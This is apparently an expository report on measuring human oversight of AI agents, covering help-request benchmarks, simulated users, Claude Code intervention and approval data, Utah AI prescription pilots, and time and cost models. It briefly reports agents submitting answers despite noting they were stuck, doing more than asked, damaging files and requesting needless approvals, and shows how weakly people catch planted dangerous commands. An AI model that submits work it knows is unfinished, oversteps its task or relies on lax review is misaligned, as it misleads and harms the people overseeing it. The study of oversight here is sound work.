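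The same two measures apply to the agent's help requests. Precision is the share of its questions that were necessary, and recall is the share of gaps requiring a person that it asked about. Low precision in help requests is the agent's fault, whereas in human interventions it is the fault of the person or of the rule that told them to step in. *DelegateEval* adds that a necessary question has to reach someone with the authority and knowledge to answer it, and that asking the same thing repeatedly can't count as several successes.

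The hard part is deciding what was needed. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor for coding agents and needs thousands of such decisions, so its authors have GPT-5.5 make them. For each proposed action, GPT-5.5 sees the task, the history and what the agent went on to do. It then picks one of three labels:

- "Allow" means that the agent should continue, perhaps because it is already fixing its own mistake.
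- "Redirect" means that the action may prevent completion and that advice would let the agent recover.
- "Hard pause" means that progress depends on information, permission or preferences that only a person can supply.

Under this test, stepping in is justified only if it would make eventual completion more likely, so a merely clumsy action gets "allow". This rule suits coding, but it would miss harmful actions that don't endanger completion, such as reading private files on the way to a correct repair. The labels also use hindsight that a person wouldn't have had, and they are based on a single continuation of the run. A stronger test, like Google's replays, would restart the agent from the same point several times, with and without the intervention. If the agent succeeded in three of ten runs without help and eight of ten with it, the intervention would have raised the success rate by about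 50 percentage points.

### When an agent should ask

A benchmark that tests whether agents ask for help needs someone to answer them. Real people give the most realistic answers, but they are slow and expensive, and their answers vary each time. Most benchmarks therefore have a language model play the person. The model may improvise within a role, as in τ-bench, or only give prepared answers.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used prepared answers to agents' questions in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague gives the missing information if a question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Agents that could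 not ask questions passed at most 5% of the time, so guessing rarely works.

Their main metric, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. If a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each target a different gap, its recall is 80% and its precision 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

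The table gives the results for database tasks. A pass means that at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

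These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more often. The drop is still striking, because the agents could nearly always do the work once they had the information. The two GPT models mostly failed to detect that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected this more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. No model passed more than 9.4% of the software tasks.

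An agent passes the benchmark only if it finds every gap. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in 14% of runs, and would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. That is close to Claude's pass rate, so a moderate weakness in asking about gaps is enough to produce the collapse.

Most gaps become visible only once the agent has looked at the data, so asking all the questions at the start wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers gave Claude only the task description, without its database tools, its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

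Ask-F1 has some weaknesses. Its precision formula counts every relevant question, so an agent that asked one good question ten times would score 100% precision. *DelegateEval*'s rule about repeated questions would prevent this. Because every task's instructions have gaps, the benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would bother someone whose instructions were complete. The metric gives precision and recall equal weight, although a needless question is more disruptive to a busy surgeon than to a colleague at the next desk.

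Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model asks questions. They gave a smaller model 0.3 points for each useful question and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, the model earned a further reward for the share of gaps it had found. It asked better questions and passed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with software tasks. Counting only the points for individual questions, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a useful answer is above 25%. A company whose experts' time is expensive would want a higher threshold.

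### How much a human partner helps

*HAS-Bench* has 397 tasks in coding, research, bargaining, and customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. A model, normally GPT-4.1, simulates a person who has information, preferences or authority that the agent may need. The benchmark defines five levels of human involvement and tests three: the agent works alone, the person responds when the agent asks, or the person also volunteers information at a fixed point.

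The rescue rate is the share of tasks that the agent failed alone but passed with a partner who responded. It averaged 28.1% over the six areas for GPT-4.1 and 0.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, which could make little use of the help. GPT-4.1's rate ranged from 65.4% in research to 7.1% in telecom support.

A rescue rate can't be negative, so it doesn't show any harm the partner does. GPT-4.1 passed five airline tasks alone and only three with a partner, yet its rescue rate was 7.7%. That works out to two rescues among the 26 tasks it had failed alone, and four failures among the five it had passed. On the research tasks, the partner rescued 17 and lost one. Some rescues may be luck, because each condition had only one run per task and an agent that tries again alone will sometimes succeed. A fairer comparison would give the lone agent a second attempt.

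Unprompted help from the person also had mixed effects. On coding and research tasks, it led GPT-4.1 to pass 27 tasks it had failed with a partner who only responded, but to fail 13 it had passed. In coding, the pass rate rose from 52.2% to 63.5%. In research, seven new failures nearly offset eight new passes. The paper attributes the new failures to advice that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it.

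GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, scores the quality of the exchange from 0 to 1 on three further measures. The scores below are for GPT-4.1 as the agent, working with a partner who only responded.

| Measure | Coding | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Were the agent's questions precise and necessary? | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Did the agent use the feedback it received? | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Were its requests for permission justified? | 0.15 | No requests |

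In coding, the agent asked good questions but made little use of feedback and often asked for permission it didn't need. Each score covers only the runs in which the event occurred, so an agent that asked one excellent question and missed five other gaps could have a question score close to 1. The question score resembles precision, and *HAS-Bench* has no equivalent of the recall that Trinh and colleagues measure.

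The kind of help also mattered when GPT-4.1 was limited to one type of interaction at a time. On 35 tasks with protected actions, such as changing a customer's booking, the agent never acted without approval when control was available, but it stayed within its authority only 51% of the time when it could only ask for information. When the task had hidden requirements, clarification rescued 29% of failures and feedback 17%, probably because it is easier to meet a requirement from the start than to repair finished work. In five of the six types of problem, the best single type of interaction did better than all three together, though some differences were small.

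The share of human steps doesn't predict the pass rate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the simulated person took 93.7% of the steps in bargaining, and no task passed. With GPT-4.1 in research, the person took about 20%, and the pass rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7%. In bargaining, changing only the simulated person's manner changed GPT-4.1's pass rate by up to 63 points but the share of human steps by no more than 4. Because the pass rate is so sensitive to the person's manner, how well these results apply to real people depends on how realistic the simulation is.

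### What simulated people get wrong

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 real people, who played the same roles in its 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers. It usually did better when any of 31 models played the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

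The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give all the details at once, while a real person might begin with a first name and a vague request. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people, and 49% contained polite phrases, compared with 15%. Real customers complained and made accusations, whereas the models often changed course without objecting. A benchmark with simulated customers will probably record too few help requests, because the agent has less to ask about, and too few corrections.

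A more capable model doesn't necessarily imitate a customer better. Four models trained specifically to imitate users resembled people less than most general models did. The agent also succeeded less often with these four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor grasp of complicated roles, though it could be mistaken for realism.

The choice of simulator can also change the measured success rate as much as the difference between two agents. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

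They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. With Americans it averaged 45.2%, but there were larger errors in both directions within that average. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 31% of the Americans. Where it had passed three of five, it succeeded with 39%. Chance explains part of this, since five runs are too few to establish that a task is impossible. Chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between groups of Americans. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that testing with a single simulated customer would not show.

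Simulated customers can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who had caused each failure. In the simulated conversations, the agent alone was at fault in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With real customers, the agent was at fault in 24% and the customer in 62%, often through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's tool calls and might neglect its ability to notice when a customer has misunderstood.

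Better instructions for the simulator have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the error for some groups. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote the instructions using what they had learned about real customers, some behaviour became more human, but overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. Those people would still be playing a role, and someone with no money at stake may give up sooner or argue less than a customer whose refund is missing.

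## What intervention counts from deployed agents show

Companies whose agents are in daily use can count how often users intervene during real work. This gives the companies far more data than a benchmark with simulated users, but they don't choose the tasks and rarely know which interventions were needed.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Most of its findings on supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the company can follow those sessions from start to finish. The paper also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Anthropic can't link these calls into sessions, and agents that make many calls are overrepresented in the sample.

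For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the records themselves, so Claude judged such things as how complex a task was, whether a person was involved and why a run stopped. The researchers checked its labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved in a tool call, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The study's figures for human involvement in API calls are therefore upper limits.

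The study measures Claude Code's working time by turn. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. These turn lengths are Claude's running time, so they aren't comparable with METR's time horizons, which measure how long tasks take people.

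Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the same study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. If a session has four turns and each is equally likely to be interrupted, the share of sessions with at least one interruption would rise from 19% to 31%.

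Claude also sorted the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 interruptions by people and 500,000 completed turns. The table lists the most common ones.

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
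| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

An interruption doesn't always mean the agent failed. About one in seven interruptions came from people who had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some of Claude's stops also had little to do with its ability, since even a very capable agent has to ask for a password it doesn't have.

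Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as evidence that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Do experienced users still supervise?

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, which would explain why they also interrupt more. A user who has to approve every action can refuse a bad command before it runs, so has little need to interrupt. With automatic approval, the user can object only by stopping the agent while it is working. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action.

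This shift would explain the whole rise only if people interrupted far more often in automatic sessions than in the others. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether approval is automatic, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. For the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% while the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. Something else probably also changes with experience.

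Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. Experienced users are also a selected group. The data include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code for a week and left affect only the figures for new users. The heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

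A product's design and changes in who uses it can also affect these figures. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because users discovered the setting. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests this may be because the user base became larger and more varied, and because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

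Anthropic's interpretation is still partly convincing, because people who had stopped watching altogether would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But 9% is an average, so some experienced users may watch closely and interrupt often while others leave the agent alone. It also doesn't measure how many problems either group misses.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) helps show how much the type of work and user matter. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. This differs from experience with Claude Code, since an accountant who has never programmed can be an expert on what an accounting script must do.

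A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude, and one from an expert to about 12. After the researchers used a regression to adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each level of expertise added only 9% more actions, or about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the original difference therefore seems to come from what the experts were doing, when they did it and which model they used. The ratings can't be used to tell whether experts supervise more closely, because Claude treated being corrected by the user as one sign of expertise.

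The later study also found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Intervention counts can miss much of this human control, because someone who writes a detailed plan into the first instruction has made many decisions without intervening.

Data from outside Anthropic are harder to interpret. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code records from customers of Jellyfish, which analyses software development. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had people active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. But the same two minutes of activity would be half of a four-minute turn and only 2% of a 100-minute turn. The records also don't show whether a person was interrupting the agent or adding context. Some long runs involved little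 work to supervise. In one, the agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

### Agents that stop after a few steps

Claude Code's users can choose when to step in, but many companies set those points when they design an agent. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use, often in finance, technology or corporate services. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed agents.

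In the survey, 60 respondents with deployed agents reported how many steps their agent takes before a person has to step in. The number was at most ten for 68% of these agents and fewer than five for 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is about 56% to 80%. Selection bias may be a larger source of error than chance, because the researchers recruited respondents through events at Berkeley, an industry meetup, an online course and their own networks. They warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

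The interviews suggest that these limits are deliberate. Teams cited the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's plans and the need for quick responses. Sixteen of the 20 agents followed a workflow set in advance. One helps clinicians obtain insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Another recommends repairs to computer systems, but engineers carry out every repair, however good the recommendations are.

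An intervention rate for such an agent mainly reflects its design. If a company raises the limit from five steps to ten, the number of scheduled interventions per 100 steps falls from 20 to 10, even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before. The survey is good evidence that companies in 2025 kept their agents under close control, but it can't establish how much control the agents needed.

### What a falling rate can mean

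Interventions among Anthropic's staff fell 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have made fewer mistakes, the work may have become easier, the software may have asked for fewer approvals, or people may have overlooked more mistakes. The table uses invented per-session figures to show how each explanation could produce the same total.

| Situation | Corrections needed | Corrections made | Routine approvals | Total interventions | Mistakes missed |
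|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Better agent or easier work | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Looser permissions | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Less attentive person | 4.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

A manager who saw only the total would not know whether the number of missed mistakes had fallen by two-thirds or tripled.

Success on the hardest tasks doubled at Anthropic, which is evidence that inattention was not the main cause of the drop in interventions. If people had just stopped checking, the results should not have improved so much. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded, so a mistake that both the user and Claude missed would have counted as a success. The success rate also covers only the hardest of four task categories, while the intervention figure is an average per session, so the two changes may not have happened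 in the same sessions.

The mix of work can also change quickly. In the later study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, and the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. More valuable work isn't necessarily harder for the agent, so these figures alone don't show whether the change would raise or lower the number of interventions.

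A low rate of human involvement doesn't always mean that the work is easy. On Anthropic's public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

People also stop intervening when they give up. Anthropic found that among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. A user who gives up after one correction adds less to the intervention count than one who makes four and gets the job done.

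### People who approve almost everything

A high number of approvals doesn't mean that anyone is checking the agent's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude's requests to carry out an action. They reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they evidently pay attention to some requests.

A reviewer who approves 97% of requests may still be careful, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A careful reviewer would reject those 30 and approve the rest. A reviewer who rejected 30 requests at random would have the same approval rate but would, on average, stop only about one of the dangerous ones.

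To find out how well people review requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

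Developers might be more careful with code they depend on than the testers were, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. Anthropic used the result to support a change to its own product, but the difference between the testers and its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, was large.

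Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Participants also saw agents do more than they had asked without crossing any permission boundary, which would not show up in an approval count.

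Users can't judge some requests from what they see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request didn't give enough information (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

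Many users turn off approval requests. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop requesting approval for shell commands. Either choice lowers the number of approvals, whether the user trusts the agent or is irritated by the requests.

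### Review by schedule in Utah

In medicine, a regulator may decide how often people have to check an AI system. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The system produces a treatment plan after the patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and relaxes some rules for the company, without endorsing its technology.

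ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review.

| Patients | Approval before the prescription goes out | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription | Not needed for approval |
| Next stage, up to 500 | None | A physician reviews every case, at least weekly |
| After that | None | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

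If an approval counts as an intervention, the intervention rate is 100% for the first 100 patients and drops to zero for the next one, even though the system may not have changed. Neither rate shows how many prescriptions needed a physician's help.

The physicians' verdicts are better evidence of whether intervention was needed than the number of reviews. To move to the next stage, the system has to reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. With so few patients, meeting these targets would still leave the true rates uncertain. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement rate would be about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true risk could still be as high as 3%.

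In a similar pilot with larger numbers, the Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion, a company whose AI handles prescription renewals, to have a physician review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy. The physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, with a target of more than 99% agreement, before the company moves to monthly random samples. Legion must also report agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes to the state every month. Those reports will be better evidence of the system's safety than the falling number of reviews, provided that the physicians don't approve cases out of habit.

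### Data that would separate the causes

To rule out looser permissions, an evaluator should compare only runs with the same permission settings. This became harder for Claude Code on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made an automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. The check lets most actions through and asks a person only in some cases, such as after it has blocked three actions in a row. Approvals should have fallen sharply that month, even if the agent was no more reliable than in July. The remaining approvals also involve a different set of actions, so a rate covering both periods would mean very little.

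Evaluators need to account for task difficulty in the same way. Suppose people intervene once in an easy session and six times in a hard one. If half the sessions are hard, the average is 3.5 interventions per session. If the share of hard sessions falls to 20%, it drops to 2.0, even with the same agent and the same people. The evaluator can report interventions separately for each level of difficulty or have people repeat a fixed set of tasks every few months. The difficulty ratings must not depend on how the run went, or a better agent will make the tasks look easier.

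Finding missed interventions requires examining turns that nobody interrupted. Suppose that people interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and reviewers judge that 60 of those interruptions were needed. The reviewers then read a random sample of 200 of the other 910 turns and find 10 in which someone should have stepped in. At that 5% rate, about 46 of the 910 turns needed an intervention, so people caught roughly 60 of 106 problems, or 57%. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be from about 42% to 71%.

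Two independent reviewers can also help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose that one physician in the Utah pilot objects to eight prescriptions and the other to six, with four in common. The second physician caught four of the first one's eight, which suggests that the second catches about half of all errors. The second physician's six would then be half of about 12 errors. Together the physicians found ten, so about two got past both. The real number may be higher, because an error that is hard for one physician to notice is probably hard for the other too.

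Planted errors measure attention most directly, because the evaluator knows how many there are. If people intervene less often on the same tasks with the same permissions, but still catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If they catch fewer, they are intervening less at least partly because they are paying less attention. The planted errors have to be harmless, as they were in Anthropic's test, and similar to the mistakes the agent makes, because people who catch an obviously destructive command may still miss a wrong figure in a report. People who learn that some errors are planted may also start to look for them.

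## Using the four measures together

Suppose a company is choosing between two agents for a task that takes a person 60 minutes. Agent A succeeds 70% of the time, takes 10 minutes per run and needs no interventions. Agent B succeeds 90% of the time, but each run takes 30 minutes plus two 3-minute interventions, during which the agent waits. After every run, a person spends 10 minutes reviewing the result and does the whole task by hand if the agent failed.

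B has the better completion rate, while A is faster and needs less help. To choose between them, the company has to convert the measures into a common unit, and the person's time is often the most useful one.

### Total human time

Total human time is everything a person spends on the task: interventions, review, and redoing the work when the agent fails.

| Minutes per task, on average | Agent A | Agent B |
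|---|---|---|
| Agent's working time | 10 | 30 |
| Interventions | 0 | 6 |
| Review | 10 | 10 |
| Redoing failed tasks | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| Total human time | 28 | 22 |
| Elapsed time | 38 | 52 |

B saves the person 6 minutes per task compared with A, but the finished work arrives 14 minutes later. In an eight-hour day, someone who can do other tasks while the agent runs would get through about 17 tasks with A and 22 with B. Someone who has to wait for the agent would finish about 13 with A and 9 with B, only slightly more than the 8 they could do by hand.

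B's advantage also depends on how much of a person's time each intervention takes. Someone who breaks off other work to answer a question has to remember what the agent was doing, then find their place in their own work again afterwards. If this means each intervention takes 6 minutes, B's human time rises to 28 minutes and its advantage is gone, although there are still two interventions.

The choice of agent also depends on task length. If a person needs h minutes to do the task by hand and the other figures stay the same, the human time in minutes is 10 + 0.3h with A and 16 + 0.1h with B. These are equal when h is 30, so A is better for shorter tasks and B for longer ones. Below about 14 minutes, doing the task by hand takes less time than reviewing A's work and repairing its failures.

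A rare accident can outweigh the time B saves. If B caused one serious accident in every 400 tasks and A caused none, B would save 40 hours between accidents, at 6 minutes per task. A would be the better choice if fixing the accident took longer than that.

### Trying again before doing it by hand

So far, the person took over after one failure. They could also run the agent again, up to n times, and do the task by hand only if every attempt fails. The expected time is then

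T = (m + r) × (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w + (1 − w)^n × h

where m is the time for a run, r the review time, w the success rate and h the time a person needs. The second attempt takes place only if the first failed, which has a probability of 1 − w, the third only if both failed, and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of attempts, (1 − (1 − w)^n) / w. The last term is the chance that all n attempts fail, multiplied by the time the person then needs.

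For elapsed time, m is 10 minutes for A and 36 for B, including the interventions. For human time, m + r becomes the minutes the person spends on each attempt, which is 10 for A and 16 for B.

| Attempts allowed | Elapsed time, A | Elapsed time, B | Human time, A | Human time, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 28.0 | 22.0 |
| 2 | 31.4 | 51.2 | 18.4 | 18.2 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
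| No limit | 28.6 | 51.1 | 14.3 | 17.8 |

B needs less human time than A when the company allows one attempt, but more when it allows three. Retries help A more because it fails more often and each new attempt requires only a review from the person.

Another attempt takes m + r minutes and has a chance w of saving the person h minutes, so it is worthwhile when w is greater than (m + r)/h. For A's elapsed time, the threshold is 20/60, or 33%. This condition doesn't include the number of earlier failures, so taken literally, it implies that an agent worth trying once is worth trying again no matter how many times it has failed.

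That absurd result comes from assuming that attempts are independent. If A always fails the same 30% of tasks, a second attempt never succeeds, and allowing one raises the elapsed time from 38 to 44 minutes instead of lowering it to 31.4. Real agents are usually between these two extremes. The imaginary agent modelled on GPT-5 succeeds on 50% of first attempts, but on only 17% of attempts at tasks it has just failed. The company should therefore compare the threshold with the success rate on tasks that have already failed once.

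The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses a fifth of A's failures, the human time for a single attempt falls from 28 minutes to 24.4, because the person redoes fewer tasks. The company's records would show an improvement, but 6% of the tasks would go out wrong.

Two further assumptions are that the person's own work is always correct and that failed attempts leave nothing to clean up. Cancelling a duplicate booking, for example, would take time that the formula doesn't include.

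### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to professional work. This OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work professionals had produced in their jobs. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The success rate w is the share of comparisons in which they preferred the model's work.

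The professionals estimated that they needed an average of 404 minutes per task, and other experts checked these estimates. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. The table gives the resulting speed-ups, where 2 means twice as fast as an expert without AI.

| Model | Win rate | Counting only the model's time | One attempt, then by hand | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
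| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 finished its part in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times as fast as a professional. But with review and repairs included, the expected time was 360 minutes, compared with 404 for a professional working alone. The threshold (m + r)/h is about 28% here, so o4-mini barely saved any time, and GPT-4o, the fastest of the four models, added more time than it saved.

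These results are from autumn 2025, and newer models should win more often. But if the expert still spends 109 minutes on review, even a model that always won could make the work only about 3.6 times as fast. Making the model faster would hardly help, since its 4.5 minutes are a small part of the total.

The speed-up depends heavily on the standard for success. The formula has the expert redo everything that isn't better than a professional's work, although much of it would be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only the bad or catastrophic work, they would redo at most about 18% of the tasks, and the speed-up for one attempt would be around 2.2 instead of 1.12. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that would be harmful or dangerously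 wrong in real use, and the formula doesn't include the damage such mistakes would cause.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula also underestimates the model in one respect, because after a failure a professional would improve the instruction and probably review the next version faster. But the calculation leaves out the time spent writing the original instruction. The tasks came with detailed instructions, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average. A single attempt with GPT-5 saves 44 minutes, so an expert who spent longer than that explaining the task would have finished sooner doing it alone.

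### Cost per success

Money is another common unit. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct answer as

cost per success = cost of one attempt / success rate

This is the formula for unlimited attempts, with money replacing time and review left out. It also assumes that attempts are independent, and it gives an infinite cost if the model never succeeds.

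If a run costs $1 with A and $3 with B, the cost per success is $1.43 for A and $3.33 for B. But if the person's time costs $60 an hour and the company allows one attempt, the whole task costs $29 with A and $25 with B, so A is more expensive despite its lower cost per success. In GDPval, a GPT-5 run cost about 76 cents, or roughly $2 per win, while unlimited attempts with an expert's review cost about $222 per win. Cost per success alone works well where a program can check the answer, as it could for many of the problems that Erol and colleagues used.

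To avoid infinite costs, the calculation includes a human expert as an alternative and uses the cheaper of the model and the expert for each problem. On competition maths, the average cost was $2.85 with OpenAI's o1 and an expert available, and $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and an expert, although o1 costs more per token. On two-digit additions, o1 was about 350 times as expensive as GPT-4o mini. The calculation assumes that users know in advance which option will be cheaper for each problem. In practice, they would often pay for some failed attempts before finding out.

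Cost per success also doesn't show how many tasks an agent completes. An agent that costs 10 cents per run and succeeds 10% of the time has the same cost per success as one that costs 90 cents per run and succeeds 90% of the time. So evaluators often plot completion rate against cost and draw a curve, called the Pareto frontier, through the agents that complete the most tasks for their cost.

An agent can be below this curve even if no single competitor beats it on both measures. Suppose one agent completes 40% of tasks for $10, a second completes 60% for $100, and a third completes 45% for $55. A company that sent half its tasks to each of the first two would complete 50% for the same $55, so it has no reason to use the third.

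### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) presents such curves from 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. The tasks covered coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and the runs cost about $40,000.

The most expensive agent was on the curve for only one of the nine benchmarks. On the other eight, a cheaper agent did at least as well. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Claude Sonnet 4 with one harness cost $1,577, while GPT-5 with another cost $171 and had a completion rate about two percentage points higher. The cost ratio was even larger for two agents on the website of the leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*. Both scored 9.2% on the science benchmark SciCode, but one cost $111.11 and the other $1.74.

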